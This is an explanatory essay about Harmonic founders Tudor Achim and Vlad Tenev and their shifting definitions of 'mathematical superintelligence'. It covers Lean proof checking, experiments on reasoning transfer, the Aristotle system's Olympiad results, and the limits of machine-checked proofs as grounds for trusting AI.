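# Mathematical superintelligence as Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev describe it

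## What Achim and Tenev mean by mathematical superintelligence

Mathematical superintelligence, or MSI, is what the AI company Harmonic calls its goal. Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev founded Harmonic in Palo Alto, California, in 2023. In interviews, posts and press releases since 2024, they have usually used the term to mean an AI system that does mathematics better than people do. They have also used it for a product that Harmonic had already launched, and for a way of building AI in which a computer checks every step of the reasoning. The differences matter because the founders base large claims on MSI: that skill in formal mathematics leads to skill in reasoning generally, that machine-checked output makes AI trustworthy, and that AI would soon solve famous open problems.

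Achim, the chief executive, came to this from machine learning. He has a computer science degree from Carnegie Mellon and was a doctoral candidate at Stanford, according to Stony Brook University's speaker biography for his talk to mathematicians, *The Future of Formal Mathematics is Here*. The papers on his own page range from methods of probabilistic inference to a 2022 model that generates protein structures. He dropped out of the doctorate to build Helm.ai, a self-driving car startup where he was chief technology officer. He had earlier worked at the question-and-answer site Quora, according to an interview outline from The Generalist, a podcast.

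Tenev is better known as co-founder and chief executive of the share-trading company Robinhood. He went to Stanford to study physics, switched to mathematics, and started a doctorate at UCLA, where Terence Tao, one of the most celebrated living mathematicians, taught his first-year analysis course. He left after a year. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About…*, a 2024 interview with one of Harmonic's investors, he cheerfully calls himself a dropout. He is executive chairman of Harmonic, which Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood CEO's AI Math Startup Valued at Nearly $900 Million* (2025) describes as a non-operating role.

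### Lean, and what it means to check a proof

Almost everything Achim and Tenev say about MSI assumes the use of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura created it to verify software, and Tenev thinks nobody expected so many mathematicians to adopt it.

Achim gave a very small example of a proof in *Mathematical Superintelligence*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Suppose A is true, A implies B, and B implies C. The theorem is that C is true. The first step of the proof derives B from A and "A implies B", and the second derives C from B and "B implies C".

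A checker can verify a proof without any information about what A, B and C mean. At each step, it tests whether the rule being used is in its rule book and whether everything the rule requires is already available. Achim compares this to chess. A theorem states that play can get from one position to another, and a proof lists the moves. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks each move against the rules and confirms that the last position is the one stated in the theorem.

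Lean does this with types. In most programming languages a type marks what kind of thing a value is, a whole number or a piece of text, and the compiler rejects a program that hands text to a function that needs a number. In Lean a mathematical statement is itself a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. So a theorem becomes a function. As Achim explained to Sequoia Capital, the input types are the theorem's assumptions and the output type is its conclusion, and if someone writes a function with those types and it compiles, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. His A, B and C example fits on one line:

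```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (a : A) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) : C := g (f a)
```

Here `a` is a proof of A, `f` turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and `g` turns any proof of B into a proof of C. Lean checks `g (f a)` from the inside out. Since `a` is a proof of A, `f a` is a proof of B, so `g (f a)` is a proof of C, which is the type given just before the `:=` in the theorem. Lean would reject `g a`, because `g` needs a proof of B and `a` proves only A.

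Research mathematics needs more than the logic in that example. Achim told his host that Lean's own logic, the calculus of constructions, is richer, and that proofs in Lean typically rest on three further axioms. Two are technical rules about when two things count as equal. The third is the axiom of choice, which Achim explains as allowing one to pick an element from any non-empty set. All three are short enough to fit in a tweet. Apart from the axioms, Tenev lists a bug in the kernel and an incorrectly stated theorem as the two things that can still go wrong.

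Mathlib is an open library of mathematics that contributors have written and checked in Lean. A new proof can use its theorems much as a program calls functions from a library, so nobody works up from the axioms each time. When Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it returned a pointer to the existing Mathlib theorem for that fact.

A proof written in Lean is a *formal* proof. An *informal* proof is what mathematicians have always written, an argument in prose and symbols that another person has to read and judge. Harmonic's *One month in*, a post from the summer of 2024, prints one proof in both forms. The problem comes from the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students. It takes whole numbers a > b > c > d > 0 with

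ac + bd = (b + d + a − c)(b + d − a + c)

and asks for a proof that ab + cd is not prime. The prose version assumes that ab + cd *is* prime, looking for a contradiction, and then remarks that rearranging the given equation yields b² + bd + d² = a² − ac + c². A reader does the algebra or takes it on trust. In the Lean version that equation is a separate claim, followed by a command that calls a routine for linear arithmetic, and the kernel checks what the routine produces. The line after it is much uglier, a thicket of commands and stray inequalities that few people would want to read. Aristotle wrote the Lean version from the prose one. Harmonic calls such translation autoformalization, and it matters to the founders' plans because most existing mathematics is in prose and most mathematicians do not write Lean.

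### The founding year, mostly from memory

No known public statement by either founder dates from 2023. Their known comments about that year came later, when they knew how things had gone.

Achim gave the fullest recollection, on the February 2026 podcast. In 2023, he said, AI models did high-school mathematics badly, and a year earlier they had done elementary-school mathematics badly. The founders imagined someone asking a model, ten years on, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. The model might produce 100,000 pages, which would probably contain a mistake and which no human could take in anyway. From this thought experiment they drew two hypotheses: that formal output would make such a proof digestible and trustworthy, and that it would make reinforcement learning more efficient. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and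 an algorithm adjusts it towards the ones that earn a reward, here a proof that Lean accepts. Achim was speaking in hindsight, and added that both hypotheses had since "been proven out".

Both founders also attribute the company's timing to language models and Lean 4. Achim told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that he had discussed machine theorem proving with a friend in 2015 and 2016, when no good system existed for choosing among the infinitely many possible next steps in mathematics, unlike the limited set of moves in Go. He said that language models had since made the choice tractable, and that Lean 4, the version mathematicians now use, was officially released in September 2023. Tenev said in 2026 that GPT-4 and Lean 4 both matured at about the time the company started. That is slightly loose, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, half a year before the date Achim gave for Lean 4. In a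 September 2024 funding announcement, Harmonic said its mission began "about a year ago", which fits the Lean date better.

The earliest account of Achim and Tenev's motive is second-hand. Jan Hammer, a partner at Index Ventures, which invested in Harmonic, wrote in *Solving the AI Reasoning Gap*, a post of 23 September 2024, that both men had become fascinated by the idea of using AI on a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. According to Harmonic's web page *Building the world’s most advanced reasoning engine*, as it stood in November 2026, the two founders asked on the same day whether AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and prove that its solutions were correct. The "same day" detail may have been added to make a better story, but the concern with checking probably was not, because it appears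 throughout Harmonic's first public documents.

### Three meanings

Tenev announced Harmonic on X in June 2024. In the post, quoted in Benzinga's *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev Announces Launch Of Harmonic AI Research Lab*, he defined mathematical superintelligence as AI with mathematical reasoning abilities greater than those of humans. This is the earliest dated definition. It requires only a level of ability, so a system that wrote all its proofs in English could meet it.

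Harmonic's first post on its own site is undated, but it announced a benchmark result that the company's timeline also places in June 2024. The post instead emphasizes safety through verification. Harmonic wrote that AI needs reasoning that others can verify if it is to be "truthful, explainable, and aligned with us", and that models with automatically checkable reasoning would be "fundamentally safe" in ways that existing models were not. The post does not define MSI, but a reader would take it to mean a kind of AI that is safe because a machine can check its reasoning.

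Descriptions of MSI included both the level of ability and the method from the first month, though neither implies the other. A system could surpass every living mathematician and still write proofs in prose that nobody can check. A weak prover attached to Lean would never get a false proof past the kernel, but it would never prove anything interesting either. Harmonic's announcements of September 2024 did not separate the two. The company's own post defined MSI as AI with mathematical capabilities "superior to that of humans". *Harmonic* (Chowdhry, 2024) reported wording from the same funding round that also credited MSI with eliminating hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models produce.

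On 28 July 2025, Harmonic released a phone app for Aristotle, which its press release called the "First Mathematical Superintelligence (MSI) AI App", and announced a gold-medal-level result on that year's IMO problems. The release describes MSI as a technique ("Aristotle's use of MSI verifies accuracy"), as a model designed to work at a level far beyond human abilities, and, in the closing paragraph about the company, as something Harmonic "is developing", even though the first MSI app came out that day. A gold medal at the IMO is impressive, but dozens of teenagers win one every year, so the app did not meet Tenev's definition from the year before.

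Later in 2025, Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* described the same result as a step *towards* MSI, which it called "a future of AI". The blurb for a keynote by Achim, SoS-VO's *From Gold Medals to Guaranteed Reasoning*, still applies the term to a product, crediting Harmonic with the first consumer-facing MSI model. It defines MSI as AI that reasons through mathematics "as opposed to language prediction", but Aristotle relies on language models. Achim said in February 2026 that they propose and score its proof steps and suggest intermediate results. Aristotle is distinctive because Lean checks what those models write.

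In that interview, which The Cognitive Revolution released on 18 February 2026, Tenev gave the clearest statement of MSI as a method. Recalling how the founders arrived at the concept by combining two maturing technologies, he said it "really means the combination of formal verification and formal tools with artificial intelligence." Taken literally, this definition covers systems that already existed, and not only at Harmonic. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof would qualify, since Tenev described it in the same conversation as a formal system that reached silver-medal level in 2024. About half an hour later, Achim said he had not yet seen "the spark of superintelligence" in these models, meaning a breakthrough idea beyond human comprehension. The two founders were using "superintelligence" differently, and neither remarked on it.

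In August 2026 Achim gave the most demanding definition of MSI so far, a system better at mathematics than all humans together, however it is built. He said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or the Hodge conjecture, both Millennium Prize Problems, would be a sign of it. (Within three months, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that used the company's Claude model and ran to 17 million lines of Lean, Amprazis (2026) reported in *Η Claude της Anthropic φέρεται να έλυσε την Υπόθεση Riemann*.) "All humans together" is a much higher bar than the 2024 wording, "superior to that of humans", which could mean better than most people, the best mathematician, or the whole profession.

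Achim's August definition contradicts the one Tenev gave in February. Tenev excluded AI without formal verification, whereas Achim would count any system that was good enough as MSI, however it was built, including one that never used Lean or one built by a competitor.

Most of these statements are consistent on a charitable reading, in which MSI is the goal, formal verification is the method Harmonic is betting on, and the founders sometimes use the goal's name for the method. This is probably close to what they think. It is also the reading to judge their claims by, since it is the only one on which MSI might never be achieved. However, it doesn't account for the July 2025 app, and it is hard to square with Tenev's "really means".

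### Achim's TED talk

Achim argued for this path at length in a TED talk, *The path to mathematical superintelligence*. The outline of his argument comes from Recall's *The Path to Mathematical Superintelligence* (2026), a machine-generated summary dated 12 August 2026, so small details may be wrong. In the summary, Achim treats 2025 as the present and says that automated systems solved five of the six problems at the "most recent" IMO in machine-checkable form. This suggests he gave the talk in the second half of 2025, before the August 2026 definition.

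Achim begins with how mathematicians have always established results. One person has an idea and writes it down, and others read it and come to trust it. This process was already difficult to sustain before AI. After Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, several teams needed years to work through it and fill the gaps. Achim says an AI model can now produce a purported solution to a hard contest problem in four hours, and an expert may need up to an hour to check it. At those rates, four copies of the model would keep one expert busy full time. Soon there will be thousands of such proofs, aimed at much harder problems, and only a few thousand people with the training to review them, all of whom have other jobs.

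His solution draws on Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who in the seventeenth century imagined a perfect logical language, an encyclopedia of verified knowledge written in it, and an engine to derive new facts. Achim had already told Sequoia Capital about Leibniz in 2024. In the modern version, Lean is the language and Mathlib, at around two million lines, is the encyclopedia. AI is the engine, since people are too imprecise to enjoy writing Lean, and the Lean compiler does the checking. Humans still pose the questions and exercise judgement.

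The argument about the bottleneck is strong, because if machines write proofs faster than people can read them, something other than people has to check them. But this is a reason to use formal proof, and it would apply equally if the proofs were mediocre, so it doesn't show that a system that writes Lean will become superhuman.

### From alignment to open access and verified software

The founders' stated reasons for wanting MSI have changed about as much as their definition of it. In its first post of 2024, Harmonic said its customers would be industries where failure is dangerous, and named aerospace, chip design, industrial systems and healthcare. It promised them AI that is truthful and aligned.

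In 2025 the focus shifted to the contest result and the consumer app. The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* described how users could scan a problem with a phone camera and get back a solution with its Lean code. This was closer to homework help than to aerospace, though Harmonic planned to expand beyond education into fields such as physics and computer science.

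Harmonic opened a programming interface to Aristotle in October 2025 and dropped the waiting list in January 2026. In *Aristotle's waitlist is gone*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Sharpe (2026) reported that Aristotle filled gaps in simple proofs faster than he could but that the results were "not very nice-looking". Achim replied the same day to ask what he should improve. That month Harmonic also offered $1 million in sponsorships for students and researchers to speed "the advent" of MSI, a phrase that again places MSI in the future.

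Both founders have given a principled reason for open access as well as a commercial one. Harmonic could have kept Aristotle in-house, hired mathematicians to work on problems in secret and announced the results. Achim said they preferred to let users decide which mathematics matters through the problems they submit. Tenev described as dystopian a world in which a few AI labs make all the discoveries and capture the value, and contrasted it with one in which millions of people make discoveries using AI tools. He wants humans "in charge and calling the shots". A month later he introduced Aristotle Agent, a version that can work unaided for up to 24 hours, as the "world's first autonomous mathematician", according to *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev touts autonomous mathematician as Harmonic unveils Aristotle Agent*. The two statements are compatible if humans pick the problems and the machine proves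 the results, but the slogan suggests less human control. Harmonic's focus returned to mathematicians in July 2026 with a benchmark made jointly with the American Institute of Mathematics, whose director, Sergei Gukov, praised it for centring their needs, as Axios' *Harmonic launches new AI math benchmark* (2026) reported.

Verified software was part of the idea from the start, and by late 2026 it had become the main pitch. In the 2024 interview, Tenev expected that within five to ten years most new software would come with a proof that it is correct, because AI would drive the cost of such proofs towards zero. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, from December 2025, reported a score of 96.8% on a code verification benchmark. Summation's March 2026 podcast episode, *Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim on mathematical superintelligence*, has "the end of buggy software" in its title. In October 2026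 Harmonic extended Aristotle to C, the language of much of the world's basic software, and to Verilog, which engineers use to describe computer chips, returning to some of the industries it had named in 2024.

Alignment dropped out of their account. When Labenz asked about safety in February 2026, Tenev said he was not so worried for now, because Aristotle's only output was Lean files, but that Harmonic would have to take safety much more seriously once it connected the system to the outside world. Harmonic kept more of its language about truth. On a sponsor's card for a 2026 event, it still called truthful and interpretable AI a problem for formal systems. The phrase "mathematical superintelligence" has become less prominent. On the company's web page in November 2026, it appears only in the timeline, under the entries for 2023 and January 2026. The headline is about a "reasoning engine",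 which Harmonic's first post had called a "mathematical reasoning engine".

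## The claim that formal mathematics leads to general reasoning

Harmonic's founding thesis combines two independent claims. The first is that an AI system that gets very good at mathematics will also reason well in science, engineering and perhaps everything else. This is a claim about transfer, meaning improvement in one field caused by training in another. The second is that training on formal proofs makes a system better at mathematics than training on prose does. Training in mathematics could improve reasoning everywhere even if formal proofs in Lean contribute nothing to that improvement, or training on Lean proofs could produce a system that is superb at mathematics but no use in other fields.

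### "Math is reasoning"

The founders' slogan for the idea that mathematical skill carries over to other subjects is that math is reasoning. Achim defines mathematics very broadly. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it is the process of breaking one's understanding into small logical steps that other people can check, and his examples included doing one's taxes and thinking about the beginning of the universe. That makes the slogan true almost by definition, but it doesn't follow that practising number theory will make a model better at doing taxes.

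Their evidence for that further step is mostly about people. In 2024 Achim told Sequoia Capital that people who become very good at mathematics tend to be good at other quantitative work, and that Harmonic was betting on the same pattern in AI. Tenev offered himself as an example. He took almost nothing but mathematics at Stanford because he thought business problems would be easy after abstract algebra. Five years later, as an entrepreneur, he found he could pick up code and contracts without much trouble.

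Selection may explain some of the apparent benefit of studying mathematics. Tenev says he was really good at math from early childhood, so he would presumably have found contracts easier than most people do, whatever he studied. If one underlying ability helps with both algebra and contracts, the two skills will go together even if studying algebra does nothing for reading contracts. Podcasts also tend to invite people who succeeded, not mathematicians whose startups failed. Separating the effect of training from that of talent would require comparing similarly able people who did and didn't study mathematics, and neither founder cites such a comparison.

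Achim's other argument is about AI. He called it "an open secret in the industry" that training on a lot of code makes models better at reasoning benchmarks, and he expected rich mathematical data to help more. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) gives mixed support for this. In its experiments, small models learned by reinforcement to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Practice on mathematics improved their choices on code, but practice on code improved their choices on mathematics only slightly. The paper attributes this to unit tests, which run a program on a limited set of inputs and let some buggy programs through, so the reward is noisier than in mathematics. This counts against the analogy with code but in favor of Harmonic's approach, which relies on a clean reward. But the experiments tested a narrow skill, and Achim was probably talking about the code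 in the huge body of text that models learn from first.

He also draws on the physicist Eugene Wigner's essay on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics. Nineteenth-century geometry looked impractical until Einstein needed it, and number theory now secures the digital economy. These examples are a good reason to want more mathematics, but they are little evidence that skill in mathematics transfers to general reasoning, because in both cases people carried the mathematics over into the new field.

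### How far the founders expect it to reach

Achim and Tenev disagree about whether a mathematical system will write great history essays. In 2024 Achim doubted that one would do so soon. Tenev thought that in the long run anything was in scope, "even the history essay", and credited his own good history essays to his mathematical skills. Achim replied, "We'll see." They still disagreed in February 2026, when Achim said such a system would ultimately be limited to problems where people can agree on what counts as a valid sequence of reasoning steps. A little later he set the limit at anything "quantitative and logical in nature". Tenev could imagine a system that took in the news, turned it into axioms and checked facts.

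Achim's boundary is sensible, but it describes what a tool like Lean can check, not what a model will learn. His examples beyond mathematics were a cryptographic program in which no two inputs may give the same output, and an autopilot controller that must never become unstable. In each case someone restates the problem as a theorem and the system proves it. That would make a prover useful in many more industries even without any transfer to general reasoning. The history essay is the harder test because it can't be restated as a theorem.

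Labenz, the podcast's host, had asked Aristotle to prove that all is love. It replied that this was a philosophical statement outside Lean's scope. Tenev said that Aristotle's first version would have built a theory for the request and returned a correct proof. That proof would have rested on whatever definitions of "all" and "love" the system had made up, so nobody would have learned anything about love from it.

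### Experiments on transfer

Researchers can test transfer directly by training a model on mathematics alone and then testing it on other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, surveyed more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had failed to transfer their gains to other fields. The models differed in too many ways to show why, so the team ran a controlled study. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had learned from text but had no further training, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, while the other learned by reinforcement, with a reward for reaching the right answer. The scores below are percentages.

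| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table, while the copy trained by imitation got worse at programming and following instructions. This is the most favorable experimental result for Achim and Tenev's claim, since Harmonic also trains by reinforcement learning.

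The size of the effect is less clear. Huan and colleagues summarize it with a transferability index. They calculate the relative gain on each test, (new score − old score) / old score, and divide the average gain on a group of non-mathematical tests by the average gain on mathematics tests. The reinforced model's index is about 80% for other reasoning tasks, but nearly all of that comes from the planning test, where its score rose sixfold. Without that test, the published scores give an index of about 15%. Imitation raised the planning score even further while badly damaging other skills, so the untrained model was probably failing the test for a mundane reason, such as not giving its answers in the expected form.

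A smaller model did worse. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, then tested every copy in all four domains. Training on mathematics helped least on GPQA, the science test. It raised the score from 10.7% to 19.6%, still below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four choices, while training on puzzles raised it to 29.2% and training on science to 36.9%. On the logic test, training on mathematics raised the score from 21% to 30%, while training on logic raised it to 98%.

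Transfer into mathematics was much stronger. Training on logic problems about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie improved the mathematics score by 24 points, nearly as much as the 26 points from training on mathematics itself. Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training text, and that almost any reinforcement learning brings it out. If so, some of the apparent transfer between fields is the model learning to use what it already had. The effect of mathematics on science depended on the order of training. Training on mathematics before science raised the final science score slightly, from 38.3% to 40.8%, but training on it after science cut the score to 25.4%.

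In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the data from the 2025 study. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions.

Their explanation is that reinforcement mostly changes which strategies a model reaches for. Suppose that S is the set of strategies that training favours for a new problem and V is the set that would actually work on it. In their simplified mathematical model, training leaves the original preferences intact within S and removes everything outside it, so

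P(valid strategy after training) = P₀(S ∩ V) / P₀(S)

where P₀ gives the probabilities before training. Say a model originally picks strategy A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20%, and mathematics rewards A and B. On a new task that needs B, the chance of picking it rises from 30% to 37.5%. On a task that needs C, it falls to zero. Real training is messier than this. When Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but about one answer in eight used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier samples for that question.

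If this is roughly right, "math is reasoning" is too simple, because mathematics would help with tasks that share its strategies and could hurt performance on tasks that don't. That fits Achim's caution about history essays better than Tenev's optimism.

These experiments rewarded correct final answers to ordinary problems and did not use Lean, so they bear on mathematics in general and only indirectly on Harmonic's kind. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) comes a little closer. Its reward came from programs that check whether a proposed counterexample works. The training improved results on four standard benchmarks, though all four test mathematics, and the gain came from the reinforcement stage rather than the imitation stage. *PhysProver* (2026) used Lean to train a model on physics problems and test it on mathematical ones. The model's results improved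 overall but got worse on problems from the AIME, a difficult American contest. Both the training and the test were formal proof. There appears to be no published study that trains a model on Lean proofs and then tests it on anything outside formal proof.

Harmonic doesn't appear to have published a measurement of transfer either. Its technical report, *Aristotle* (2025), asserts that mathematical reasoning could "unlock a much broader set of reasoning abilities", but demonstrates breadth only within mathematics. A companion post from Harmonic said the design could extend "far beyond mathematics" to code, engineering and science, but gave no figures. The closest result is the company's 96.8% on code verification, which involves proving theorems about programs. Aristotle's training starts from an existing language model, so Harmonic could easily test for transfer by giving that model and the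 trained one the same science exam.

### The training loop

Achim and Tenev's case for the formal route rests on a loop that can run without people. As the technical report and the 2024 interview describe it, it goes like this:

1. Harmonic collects mathematical statements. A model translates them into Lean and uses Lean's error messages to correct its translations.
2. The system attempts to prove each statement, with many attempts in parallel.
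3. Lean checks the attempts.
4. The proofs that pass, minus trivial ones, become training data, and the model learns to favour the kinds of steps they contain.
5. The improved model returns to statements that had defeated it, and to harder ones.

The proofs from step 4 are synthetic data, since no human wrote them. Achim told Sequoia Capital that they were almost the only data Harmonic could use, because Mathlib's proofs are general and compact, which makes them poor examples of problem-solving. The system gets extra training examples by treating each intermediate goal it proves as a separate solved problem. Tenev roughly measures a proof's difficulty by the number of lines of Lean it takes. A long proof can be split into shorter parts, and a model that learns to prove the parts can then attempt the whole proof.

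Tenev argued that models trained only on the internet may struggle to get much smarter than the internet. He wanted to follow DeepMind's move from AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games of Go, to AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself. Harmonic has not moved away from human data completely, and in 2026 Achim still called language models trained on human text "a great starting point".

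He thinks mathematics has an advantage over Go. In a game like Go, a program that keeps playing itself eventually reaches an optimal strategy that no system can improve on. Mathematics has no such strategy, so he thinks more computing power will keep producing a better mathematician, with "no end to it".

He is right that there will always be harder theorems, but that doesn't tell us how fast a system will improve, and progress could become too expensive long before it became impossible. Go also has an advantage over mathematics, because a program that plays itself always has an opponent of exactly its own strength and every game ends with a winner. A prover that attempts a theorem far beyond its ability may fail ten thousand times and earn no reward.

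Achim himself said that Lean can show whether an answer is correct, but not whether you are getting closer to one or getting smarter. He counted this among the "open scientific challenges". The loop's reward is unambiguous, but it arrives only at the end of a successful proof, so something else has to guide the system until then.

### Aristotle and the 2025 Olympiad

Much of Aristotle's design supplies that guidance. The version that Harmonic ran on the 2025 IMO problems had three main components.

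The core is a search program that builds Lean proofs one step at a time. A language model proposes steps and estimates how promising each resulting position is. A step can split a goal into several, all of which need proofs, so the search picks the most promising step and then works on the hardest goal that step leaves. It also tries to prove the negation of each goal, to avoid spending time on false ones.

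An informal reasoning system surrounds the search program. It writes a proof in prose, breaks it into lemmas (smaller results used to prove the main one), and translates their statements into Lean for the search program to try to prove. If the theorem is still unproved, the system marks which lemmas succeeded and revises the list. This gives Aristotle information about partial progress that a pass-or-fail result from Lean would not. Achim said that the informal system makes "enormous quantities of mistakes", which is tolerable because Lean rejects the bad proofs.

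A separate geometry solver, based on DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, works outside Lean.

Aristotle's early results came from MiniF2F, a benchmark of formal problems from school contests and undergraduate courses. In June 2024 Harmonic reported 83% when outside computer algebra programs could settle simple subproblems, and 63% when the whole proof had to be in Lean. A month later it reported 90%. These figures are now dated, and they were always hard to compare with other results because Harmonic had changed the benchmark. It corrected faulty problems and reshuffled all 488, keeping 392 for training and leaving 48 each for validation and testing, so the gap between 63% and 83% is ten problems.

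Aristotle proved five of the six IMO problems in Lean, enough for a gold medal, after people at Harmonic translated the problem statements by hand. It used a model with over 200 billion parameters, ran many copies of the lemma system in parallel, and retrained on its failed attempts during the evaluation.

But OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same level with proofs in ordinary language, which human judges graded. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model. ByteDance's Seed-Prover reached that level with formal proofs. All of them missed problem six. DeepMind had switched from its formal system AlphaProof in 2024 to an informal one in 2025. Tenev guessed that DeepMind had run AlphaProof again and that "maybe it just didn't do as well".

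The contest showed that formal training can reach gold level but isn't necessary for it. Achim replies that Harmonic was efficient, doing very well for a company with much less to spend than the big laboratories. That may well be true, and it would count in favour of the formal route. Checking it would require comparing how much computing each system used, and no such comparison seems to be public.

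Aristotle is also weak evidence for purely formal reasoning. According to the *Aristotle* report, Harmonic at first forced the model to write plain-language comments alongside its Lean steps. Later in training this was no longer necessary, because reinforcement learning favoured the comments even though the reward depended only on formal proofs. Formal work also helped correct informal reasoning. On problem four, Aristotle's prose argument confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point, and the system fixed the error while writing the Lean version.

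### Formal or informal

In a February 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Achim declared the debate between formal and informal mathematics settled, saying "clearly it's going to be formal". He immediately added that people could still argue about the most efficient way to train a model, and that some aspects of informal reasoning were helpful. His claim is therefore mainly about output, as he expects AI mathematics to end up in Lean because nobody can review enormously long prose proofs. Labenz described people who increasingly drafted proofs with OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 Pro and then took them to Aristotle to formalize. This fits Achim's prediction, but it doesn't show that a model should learn mathematics through Lean.

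A month before Achim spoke, the solution to Erdős problem 728 had shown how the two approaches could be used together, each for part of the work. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which vary widely in difficulty. This one concerns factorials (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). If a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, how large can the gap a + b − n be? The question has easy answers unless a and b are restricted, so solving it required choosing an interpretation, in which neither may be too close to n. The solution shows that, for any positive constants C₁ < C₂, there are then infinitely many examples with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

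In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics. Setting n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k turns the question into whether the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, adding 3 (11 in binary) to itself produces two carries, and C(6, 3) = 20 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof uses a counting argument to find an m that produces many carries for every relevant prime at once, while none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime.

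Sothanaphan calls it the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system. The system combined GPT-5.2 Pro, which supplied an informal argument, with Aristotle, which produced the Lean proof. Kevin Barreto operated both. The strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance, who soon extended his own methods to get similar results.

For Achim, this is a success in terms of output, because the final product was a Lean proof. But it counts somewhat against the claim that formal training is the better route to mathematical ability, because the opening argument came from a general model writing prose. One might conclude that Aristotle had become very good at translating arguments from other companies' models into Lean.

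*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes another collaboration, in which ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle formalized it. The draft relied on a function that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs but didn't. The human mathematicians noticed this only after Aristotle had finished, and were puzzled that a formal proof existed. When they translated the Lean back into prose, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with a variation that worked, and they used Aristotle's version in the paper.

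## The claim that machine-checked proofs make AI trustworthy

The founders' case for trusting AI starts from the same thought experiment as the company, a 100,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Achim thinks that if a model wrote the proof in prose, you might as well throw it in the trash. If the proof is in Lean, its length mostly stops mattering because a machine checks it. Tenev made the same point to The Cognitive Revolution about 5,000-page proofs, which he placed five years away. He said nobody will read those either, so the time needed to validate a proof must not grow in proportion to its complexity.

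The founders conclude that mathematics can largely do without reviewers. Tenev's contrast was Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof counted as complete once a group of experts agreed that it was. He said that someone with no university post could now solve an open problem with AI and would need only the Lean certificate to show that the solution was right. Achim compared this to open-source software, where a stranger can contribute code if it passes the tests. (In his own telling the project's owner also has to like the code, which is a kind of review.)

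They reason similarly about the AI itself. Labenz asked whether Harmonic had done any interpretability work, or research into what goes on inside a model. Achim replied that people often want interpretability so they can trust the system, and that "we've solved the trustworthiness question upfront" by making it answer in Lean. A reader who doubts a step can click through to the definition behind it, and keep clicking. Achim is curious about how the model finds its proofs but is content to look into that later.

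The claim is right about proofs, and few AI companies can make as strong a claim about their output. A valid proof remains valid even if the system that wrote it is unreliable or malicious. But being able to trust a proof doesn't make the AI that wrote it trustworthy, and even the proof can be trusted only under certain conditions.

### What Lean checks

Tenev's own two caveats, a bug in the kernel and an incorrectly stated theorem, are not equally serious.

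Kernel bugs do happen. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, a longtime advocate of Lean, mentions a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false proof through, in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). But the kernel is small, many people have inspected it, and other programs can recheck the same proof. The greater worry is that a formal statement may not match what somebody had in mind, which no program can check.

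Software provides the simplest example. Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. This program qualifies:

```
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

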